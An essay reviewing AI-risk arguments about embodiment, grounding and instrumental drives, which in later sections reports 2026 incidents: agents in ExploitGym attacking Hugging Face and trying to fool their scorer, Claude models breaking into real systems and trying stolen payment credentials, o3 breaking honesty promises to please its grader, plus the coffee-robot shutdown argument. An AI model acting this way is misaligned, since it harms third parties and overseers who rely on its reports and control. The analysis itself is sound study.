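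Brooks, the most famous defender of embodiment in robotics, gave the keynote at the 2007 Singularity Summit. The two attendees who described it at length did not report him using embodiment as an argument against AI risk. In their accounts, he disagreed with the AI risk community mostly about speed. *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007) reports that he pointed out he had said "when", not "if", about artificial general intelligence. According to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), he expected gradual change, in a world where people would have neural implants and be used to social robots. He thought that nobody would create a powerful AI by accident, any more than they would accidentally build a 747 in their back yard. He also suggested that people might not be smart enough to build one.

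### Do words need something behind them?

The classic statement of the claim about meaning is "The Symbol Grounding Problem", a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. He concluded that some symbols must connect directly to what a system can perceive, so that other symbols can get their meaning from them.

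Melanie Mitchell raised a related worry at the 2012 Summit, in a talk that MIRI lists as "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". According to *Finding the gorilla* (2012), a column about the event, she argued that analogies are the key to human intelligence. She also showed a clip in which Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, asked for a category called "Chicks dig me". The audience could enjoy the joke because a computer was saying it, and the columnist added that Watson didn't understand what it was saying. Temple Grandin told the same Summit that a really smart machine would think like an animal, which is closer to the embodiment thesis than anything the column reports from Mitchell.

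Mitchell later took up embodiment more directly. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) wrote that even the most advanced systems lacked a humanlike understanding of the concepts people were trying to teach them. In slides for a lecture given around the same time, she concluded that getting such concepts "may require 'embodiment'". She was suggesting a possible reason why the systems of the day were brittle, and did not claim to have proved that a body was necessary.

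### A brain in a vat

Francis Heylighen used the thesis to argue against the intelligence explosion. His paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replied to David Chalmers, who had suggested keeping an AI safe by developing it inside a sealed simulated world. Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a rich, fast exchange with the outside world through senses and movement, so nothing sealed inside a simulation would become intelligent. He expected superhuman intelligence to arise instead from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

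Heylighen's argument is uncomfortable for anyone worried about AI because it leaves open the possibility of powerful AI. If he is right, an AI needs connections to the world to be intelligent, so any AI that people can safely seal off will be stupid.

One early reply was that a program can have a simulated body. In their 2008 Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an emulation would need only some parts of a body, and they estimated how much computing power the simulation would take. They started from a simulation of 30 arm muscles and their tendons, which took an ordinary processor four minutes per frame. Scaling that up to the body's roughly 600 muscles and speeding it up would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A simulated world that convinced all the senses would take several times as much, mainly for vision. They did not expect the body to be a major bottleneck.

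Sandberg and Bostrom were comparing these figures with the 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP/s they allowed for simulating neurons. If Carlsmith's later figure of 10¹⁵ is closer to the truth, simulating a convincing body and world could take roughly half as much computing as simulating the brain, which is still feasible. The reply is weaker on the quality of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that even standing and walking involve a close interplay between nerves and mechanics, and that a newly started emulation might have to learn to use its unfamiliar limbs. They proposed testing the simulated body by connecting a real animal to it and seeing whether the animal was fooled.

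Risk writers had a different reply to the claim about danger: a system connected to a network can get people to do physical tasks for it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the program got its molecular machinery by emailing orders to laboratories. He also tried to show that a sealed system could persuade people to release it. Starting in 2002, he played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who had said that nothing would persuade them to let it out, and he won three times out of five. These conversations did test the assumption that a text channel is harmless, but they are weak evidence about anybody else because he kept them secret and had few volunteers.

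### What machines learned from text

The claim about development has failed in its strong form. AI systems that had no childhood and no hands now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years. They also pick out what is relevant in ordinary situations that nobody has described in rules, which Dreyfus thought impossible for a machine without humanlike needs. He was right that nobody could write common sense down as rules, but wrong that the alternative had to be a body. The Philosopher's *artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* identifies rule-governed symbol manipulation as the main target of embodiment theorists, and the systems that succeeded are not built that way.

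Defenders of the view that intelligence needs a body can reply that language models rely on human bodies indirectly, because people wrote the training text and filled it with what they learned by using their hands and eyes. This is true, and it explains how the models could succeed. But it also concedes that a machine can become capable without a body of its own. The early arguments about AI risk required only that a machine could become capable, whether or not it learned from its own physical experience.

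A more modest version of the claim, that a body makes learning much more efficient, is still open. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that language models need, perhaps because they can see and handle what people are talking about. The BabyLM competition, in which researchers train small language models on about as many words as a child hears, has tested part of this idea by letting entrants add images. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) recounts that those entries mostly failed to beat the baselines, and that training on captions sometimes made a model worse at language. The organisers have since dropped the image track.

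That counts against the simple idea that text models fall short because they lack pictures. But it is only weak evidence about the role of childhood, because a baby chooses where to look, shakes a rattle and finds out what happens, and captioned photographs allow none of that.

### Do models know what a flower smells like?

Psychologists can test the claim about meaning empirically by asking many people to rate words, for example by how strongly they experience "flower" by smell, and then asking a language model to do the same. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words and four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

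People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's did. The table shows how often they found no evidence of a weaker match.

| Kind of rating | Examples | No shortfall found |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | Pleasantness, size, how easy to imagine | 16 of 28 comparisons |
| Senses | Touch, smell, taste | 4 of 24 |
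| Movement | Actions with the hand, foot or torso | 2 of 20 |

Models did best on what people say about things, worse on how things feel, and worst on what people do with them, as an embodiment theorist would predict.

All six successes on senses and movement came from GPT-4. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues checked whether the images might be responsible. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more for kinds of rating that are closer to vision, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. Between PaLM and Gemini, the equivalent figure was 26%. But as Xu and colleagues recognised, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images. Taste is a useful check because photographs don't convey flavour directly. GPT-3.5's taste ratings agreed with people's far less well than people agreed with one another. GPT-4 almost closed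 that gap, but Gemini did not, though it had also trained on images, so something other than images must have helped GPT-4.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a rating task with 751 nouns, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0.87 was the estimated ceiling for people. Larger models did better, but sensory ratings remained a weak spot.

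The models did much worse when they weren't told what to rate. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and plain word association. Groups of people agreed closely on which words bring up which type of answer, with an estimated correlation of 0.97. No model's correlation with people was above 0.38. The models gave too many word associations and too few answers about feelings, and they resembled one another far more than they resembled humans. Larger models did no better. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result.

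Chlapanis and colleagues found two things that complicate the claim that a model has a hollow idea of justice because it lacks a body. Models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants were moderately closer to people, so some of the gap between models and people comes from how companies train models to answer. Training on images also did not close the gap, which is odd if missing senses are the cause.

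Another experiment suggests that the ratings are a poor measure of grounding. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of words. The correlation between how the model and people organised words by sensation and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English to 0.58. None of this training gave the model new senses. But when Wu and colleagues taught it similar material as questions and answers, its ratings hardly improved. It seems to have learned how people fill in this kind of form. If a model can match people's ratings without grounding, then failing to match them is weak evidence that it needed grounding.

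Other researchers have examined the models' internal representations. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reviews research that found that text-only models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and can extend terms such as "left" and "right" to new cases. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) compared language models with a system that learned words only by acting. This simulated agent operated on a small grid and learned to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", by imitating 10,000 demonstrations. Milano and Nolfi then measured how similarly the agent and several text-only models organised the instructions. The similarity scores were 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1, almost as high as those between different language models.

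Milano and Nolfi took this as evidence against the view that grounded knowledge requires direct experience. The result is suggestive, but the environment was very simple. The 108 instructions combine a few verbs, colours and objects, so any system that detects shared words will group them in roughly the same way. A more varied setting, such as a kitchen, would be a harder test.

A model can also have information without using it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models read a sequence of steps through a hidden map. The models' internal states came to reflect the layout of the map, but the models largely failed to use it. The paper also finds that models trained on images fail to draw on their visual representations when they work with text. The best current description of the gap might be that models contain much of what people learn through their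 senses but often don't use it unless somebody asks.

None of this settles Harnad's question about meaning. A philosopher can accept every number above and still insist that "sour" means nothing to a system that has never tasted anything. People blind from birth are a difficulty for that view, because they can use and understand colour words much as sighted people do. But they have other senses, and a language model has none. The question matters less for AI risk than it seems to, because models have become capable even though it remains unanswered.

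### Hands are still hard

Embodiment theorists' claims have held up much better for physical work. Brooks and Moravec both said that sensing and moving were the hard part, and machines can now do research mathematics but struggle with washing dishes.

In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a person was controlling it remotely, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Earlier that year the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot with two arms that worked by itself, tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it, though it made mistakes. Both companies are improving their machines quickly, so these examples will date. But in 2025 coding agents were already doing paid work for millions of people, while the household robots were still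 demonstrations or pre-orders.

Brooks thinks the gap will last. He grades his own forecasts every New Year, and he added new ones about humanoid robots in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). In an essay a few months earlier, he had argued that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity however many billions investors spend, because companies were training them largely on video, which records nothing that the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand detect. He described an experiment in which a person picked up and lit a match in about seven seconds, but took roughly four times as long with numbed fingertips, although nothing was wrong with their eyes or muscles. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026), a Los Angeles Times column, quotes him as saying that a robot as attentive as a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine".

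Brooks's explanation could mean that skilled movement needs a kind of intelligence that present methods can't produce, or that it needs data nobody has collected. The internet holds decades of people's writing but no comparable record of the forces on their fingertips. Driverless taxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities, are evidence for the second reading. Driving is a physical skill, but it depends mostly on sight and involves very little touch, and companies could record millions of miles of it. If robots become dexterous soon after someone gathers enough touch data, the lack of data was probably the main obstacle.

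### Harm without hands

The claim that a system without a body can't do much harm was doubtful even when people first made it, because human criminals were already doing a lot of harm through computers alone. In May 2021 a gang attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers with software that locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days, though the attackers had no physical contact with it. In 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. A program can also get people to act for it by hiring them, deceiving them or simply asking, and most of the world's work already begins with a message on a screen.

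So the risk writers won this argument as far as serious harm is concerned, but their most extreme scenarios require more. To do without people, a machine would have to keep power stations running and make its own chips, which at present takes millions of people. Until robots can do that work, the machine would depend on the people it threatened. Yudkowsky suggested that a program could get around this with molecular machinery it designed mostly by thinking. Heylighen's point about contact with the world has some force here, because laboratories learn by trying things that fail, and experiments take time even for a very clever experimenter. Yudkowsky's proposal depends heavily on how far thought can replace experiment, which is an open question.

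### The case from staying alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, is probably the best-known current defender of the body's importance. He mainly argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. He accepts that a machine might be intelligent without being conscious, so it would be a mistake to quote him as saying that AI can't be intelligent.

Seth's account of the brain suggests an argument that intelligence depends partly on having a body. He thinks that brains constantly make predictions, and that the most basic ones keep the body within survivable limits, such as the right temperature and enough sugar in the blood. Through emotions, an animal perceives how well this regulation is going. An animal therefore always has something at stake, which guides what it notices, when it stops and which risks it avoids. This is Dreyfus's argument about relevance with better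 biology. On this view, a machine with nothing to lose might be brilliant at well-specified tasks but unreliable when it has to decide for itself what matters.

*Glamour muscles* (2023) develops a similar idea. It argues that being embodied means continually working to keep one's body going and resist destruction, not just having a body or moving it through space. By this standard, a walking robot that does none of this work is hardly embodied, and a computer program that can't move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than the robot.

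The most interesting remaining version of the thesis is that a system judges better when its own survival is at stake. This version also depends least on a biological body. Training already gives AI systems priorities of a sort by rewarding some results over others, and these have been enough for long and complicated tasks. Engineers could test whether a stake in survival adds anything by building a system that has to maintain itself and comparing it with one that doesn't. They would have to think hard first, because the early writers on AI risk feared a machine that works to keep itself going.

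## Would an intelligent machine want power?

Several psychologists and neuroscientists thought that people who feared a machine would fight to keep itself running misunderstood where motives come from. People want status, territory and survival because ancestors who wanted those things left more descendants. A machine has no such ancestors, so it could be far cleverer than any human and want none of those things.

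### Motives that evolved

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. He attributed history's despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few technologists expected AI to develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

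Pinker returned to the subject in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he wrote, but nobody worries that they will carry off cattle. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, and Pinker thought people had mistaken these goals for part of intelligence itself. He argued that a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

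Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win a fight but don't make it want one. They noted that female Asian elephants, though intelligent, live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why the males do the fighting, which Zador and LeCun suspected was due to testosterone.

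Pinker's objection about motives is stronger than most of the others from these fields because it doesn't depend on powerful AI being far away. He did think it was far away, and wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build AGI, although DeepMind had been trying to build it since 2010.

### What a chess robot would do

Stephen Omohundro had heard this objection many times. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled people telling him that his argument applied only to evolved systems, or that it came from an insufficiently "feminine" view of intelligence. He answered by restating each of his "drives" as a sentence about a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should resist changes to its goal that would mean less chess, copy itself if the copies would play more chess, and improve its algorithms if better ones would improve its play. None of these sentences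 mentions fear, ambition or evolution. Omohundro thought the same reasoning applied to companies, committees and bacteria.

He explained in his 2008 talk why he expected advanced systems to reason this way. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could drive in circles forever, spending money on each trip without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A machine able to rewrite itself would want to remove such inconsistencies. A theorem in economics implies that it would then behave as if it were maximising a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It would also resist changes to that function, much as Gandhi would refuse the pill.

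Omohundro doubted that designers could stop this process with simple barriers. If they locked a machine out of its own code, it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build a separate program to run the changed computations. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, a machine might add a taste for revenge to its goals and tell its enemies, since this could deter them from attacking.

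The argument is weakest where it moves from consistency to power. The theorem describes consistent preferences, but it doesn't show that they concern anything beyond the chessboard. Today's chess programs beat every human player but have never resisted being shut down, because they choose among moves and have no representation of a power switch. Omohundro was talking about much more powerful systems, so these programs don't refute him, but they do show that skill at a task isn't enough to produce the drives he described. The system also needs goals about the wider world, some understanding that people might interfere, and a way to resist.

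Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested the theory against several objections, including what he called the messy case of human motivations. People rarely have one clear final goal that explains everything else they do. If advanced AI is similarly messy, predictions that assume a clear utility function will be less reliable, though a system with many muddled goals may still find money useful for most of them.

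### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the best-known short version of the argument. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. When LeCun posted the *Terminator* article on Facebook in 2019, Russell replied that anyone could build a small mathematical model of this situation without including hatred, emotion or a survival instinct.

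Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee, nothing else matters, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch and loses 0.01 points for the time this takes, its expected score is 0.99, so the best plan is to disable the switch.

LeCun answered that only very incompetent designers would give a powerful machine an objective like that without safeguards, and that designers could add more safeguards when the machine misbehaved. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch lowers the value of disabling it to 0.89, and the robot leaves it alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.80, and the robot disables it despite the penalty. A larger penalty would fix that case, but it would not stop the robot from locking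 the kitchen door instead, unless the designers had anticipated that. And if Omohundro was right that machines protect their goals, a capable one might resist the new safeguards.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Russell, Bostrom and Omohundro did not expect machines to want power innately, and Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They disagree about what happens once a machine has been given an ordinary goal and begins to plan. Pinker, Zador and LeCun mostly discussed power as something an animal wants for its own sake. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described self-preservation and resources as "useful intermediaries" to almost any final goal. Evidence about elephants is relevant to the first idea but hardly to the second, because an elephant with no interest in rank still needs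 to reach water.

Zador and LeCun wrote that a machine's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", and cited Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people. The citation weakens their reassurance because, as Mitchell (2019) pointed out in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Asimov's stories are about robots that misconstrue his laws. Mitchell made this point in a reply to Russell's book *Human Compatible*, with which she disagreed. She thought that discussions of superhuman AI suffered from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence".

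In 2018, Pinker addressed the worry that an AI could do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. He mocked the scenario in which people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam and it drowns a town. He objected that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would have to be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the machine would have to be a genius that misunderstood a simple request. He argued that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not separate features that an engineer might forget to add.

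He was right about understanding, since today's language models are very good at working out what people mean. But his first argument, that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, undermines the rest of this one, because understanding what people want isn't the same as wanting it either. A machine could know that nobody meant it to flood the town and still flood it.

### Hawkins's map

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and co-founded the brain research company Numenta, based the objection on brain anatomy in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. He argued that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain, learns a model of the world, while older areas beneath it produce hunger, fear and other drives. Like a map, the model can be used to reach a goal but does not supply one. On this view, a machine that copied only the neocortex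 would have knowledge but no desires. Hawkins accepted that a useful machine would also need goals, but he expected people to supply them and did not think a wish to dominate would appear by itself.

Neuroscientists would dispute such a clean split, since the cortex and the older areas constantly work together. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had moved into alignment research, accepted something like it when he reviewed the book that year, but he disagreed with what Hawkins concluded from it. A map does nothing until somebody uses it, and a machine that makes plans and acts on them needs some source of goals to mark certain plans as better than others. The older areas do much of this ranking in people. Byrnes thought that leaving them out creates the alignment problem, because someone then has to design a replacement, and nobody knew how to design one that would reliably produce good motives.

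Byrnes had the stronger argument, at least for machines that act. Hawkins's picture fits a language model quite well after its first stage of training, when it has learned a great deal about the world and only predicts text. But the model has also learned about people's desires and can imitate them. Companies then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent that finishes tasks. They choose what to reward but don't directly write the resulting motives, so the agent can develop a motive that did not come from evolution and that no engineer intended.

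By 2026 there were enough records of agents misbehaving to compare these ideas with their behavior. A system with a drive for power would seek it even when it was no use for the task, while a system that sought power only as a means would stop seeking it once it no longer helped. A habit learned in training might continue in situations where it helped nobody.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

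In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", data proving it got in. Roughly 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

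Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they mistakenly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues about it on Hugging Face's computers.

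The table shows why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
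| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. The same model had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out things that affected what it did.

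Still, most of this looks like seeking power as a means. The agents wanted credentials and access because they expected these to help them pass. They knew that the attack was outside their instructions, and one wrote that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". This is a real example of the gap in Pinker's argument about misunderstanding, since the agents understood the rules and broke them anyway. Occasionally an agent held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because that would be social engineering.

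The agents showed little sign of a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that risked crashing their own runs so that others could learn something. One considered that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. Omohundro's theory can explain that case, because an agent that can no longer reach its goal gains nothing by staying switched on. The theory does not explain as easily why agents shared discoveries and built tools when this did not help with their own tasks. Their helpfulness looks more like a habit. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, though METR did not investigate whether this was the cause. The agents may also have picked up the habit by imitating human writing.

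### Did the agents go rogue?

Critics of the alarm over the attack began replying before METR published anything. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compared OpenAI to someone who asks a dog to fetch a ball and leaves the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue. Buckley blamed the people who designed the test, relaxed the usual security controls and underestimated the models.

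The comparison is fair to OpenAI's role in the incident. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment that failed to contain them. This also counts against Pinker's 2015 remark that it would be "bizarre" to think roboticists would not build in safeguards. But unlike a dog that doesn't know the park is off limits, these agents had written down that Hugging Face was off limits. The absence of a secret agenda also doesn't refute the early writers on AI risk, since Omohundro's chess robot has no secret agenda either.

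ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on a more careful version, which describes the models as "means-misaligned, not ends-misaligned". They wanted what OpenAI had asked for and took forbidden routes to it. The same post quotes the researcher Herbie Bradley, who argued that cheating of this kind does not imply instrumental convergence. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts "unauthorized resource acquisition" among the worrying behaviours in the summer's incidents.

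Bradley has a point, because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different goals, and these agents all had nearly the same one. An agent that must break into computers will seek passwords. A better test would give agents unrelated goals, such as designing a bridge or planning a holiday, and see whether they still collected access they had no permission to have. The attack does show that agents can seek access as a means and keep going after recognising that they shouldn't, which is the step Pinker, Zador and LeCun had left out.

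Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR and took part in the investigation, gave a much more worried personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, but found hundreds working together on projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Some were learning to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and the same techniques altered the transcripts that people would read. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she felt the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. That judgement depends on how far one extrapolates. The agents had shown some of the skills a takeover would need, but METR found no sign that they had managed to rewrite the existing records of their actions, and none of their goals required a takeover. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation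 inside an AI company in another six months, and that this would be only a first step.

Other critics object to asking about an agent's motives at all. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one who called it a "category error" to see intent in statistically generated behaviour. Critics made similar complaints when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents on the message board as several "civilizations". They thought the metaphor distracted people from OpenAI's poor security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that OpenAI needs to be held responsible but defends the metaphor as a way to help non-experts understand the incident.

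Researchers can avoid much of the dispute about whether an agent has intentions by changing its situation and observing whether its behaviour changes too. Similarly, a person can find out what temperature a thermostat is set to without deciding whether it has intentions.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each one, the model was told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected.

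The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. It needed an account to do this, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened the account. This is a small, clear example of seeking money as a means to another goal. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task.

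Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers re-ran it from points partway through the transcript, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. It then stopped. Other copies of the model that were shown the same computer outputs without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. Anthropic called the other main problem "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

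Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised that it was on the real internet, although in most re-runs it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other systems. Its attempt to quit is hard to reconcile with a general urge to keep going.

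The recklessness could be a habit of persistence that training had rewarded, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, and adding more alignment exercises reduced it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. So a model's willingness to use forbidden means seems to depend a good deal on its training, and doesn't simply rise with ability. This gives some support to Zador and LeCun's view that people can choose what a machine's intelligence serves, though a 30% rate means they are still far from doing so successfully. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the figures may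 not apply to real systems.

### Working for the grader

The incidents show what agents did to complete a task, but a model may also learn to care about whoever scores the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the grader's preferences don't influence a model, the two copies should behave in much the same way, or follow the leadership's preference.

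| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training, so the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

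The model seems to have learned this in training, which weakens the argument that only evolution produces unwanted motives. AI never went through natural selection, as Zador and LeCun pointed out, but reinforcement learning is also a kind of selection because it strengthens whatever earned a high score. In this case it favoured attention to the grader, which is very different from alpha-male psychology but still not what the developers wanted. Models released to the public also get safety training, so these percentages don't describe the o3 that people used.

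Omohundro had described a similar problem in 2008. A chess robot whose goal was to maximize an internal count of its wins could stop playing and just raise the count. He compared this to rats that ignored food and pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through implanted wires. His solution was to define the goal as winning real games. Developers who use reinforcement learning can't do that directly, because they can reward only what a grader records.

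Højmark and colleagues could not tell whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. Seeking approval for its own sake would be close to a drive, though an artificial one, while seeking it to avoid such changes would be the goal protection that Omohundro predicted. Both kinds of model try to please the grader as long as one is present, and they would behave differently only if they believed that the grader no longer had any power over them.

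## How did early alignment research model human values?

If a capable machine will pursue almost any goal, its makers have to decide which goal to give it. Early writers on AI risk distrusted simple goals. Yudkowsky, for example, imagined an AI that learned to make people smile and then filled the solar system with tiny smiley faces. These writers thought evolution had made human values too complex to write out, so most of their proposals had the machine find out what people value.

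### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) began with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrong and asks for box A. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed an AI that would work out the volition of humanity as a whole, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be.

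Fred's other choices are harder to interpret. Suppose he decides to kill a man called Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. To reach that conclusion, an AI has to understand Fred's motives better than he does. Yudkowsky suggested that it might have a complete readout of Fred's brain state or an approximate model of his mind.

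He defined three ways a volition could be hard to use. "Spread" means nobody can predict what the person would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When combining people's volitions, the AI would give more weight to strong, clear wishes, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It would also require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

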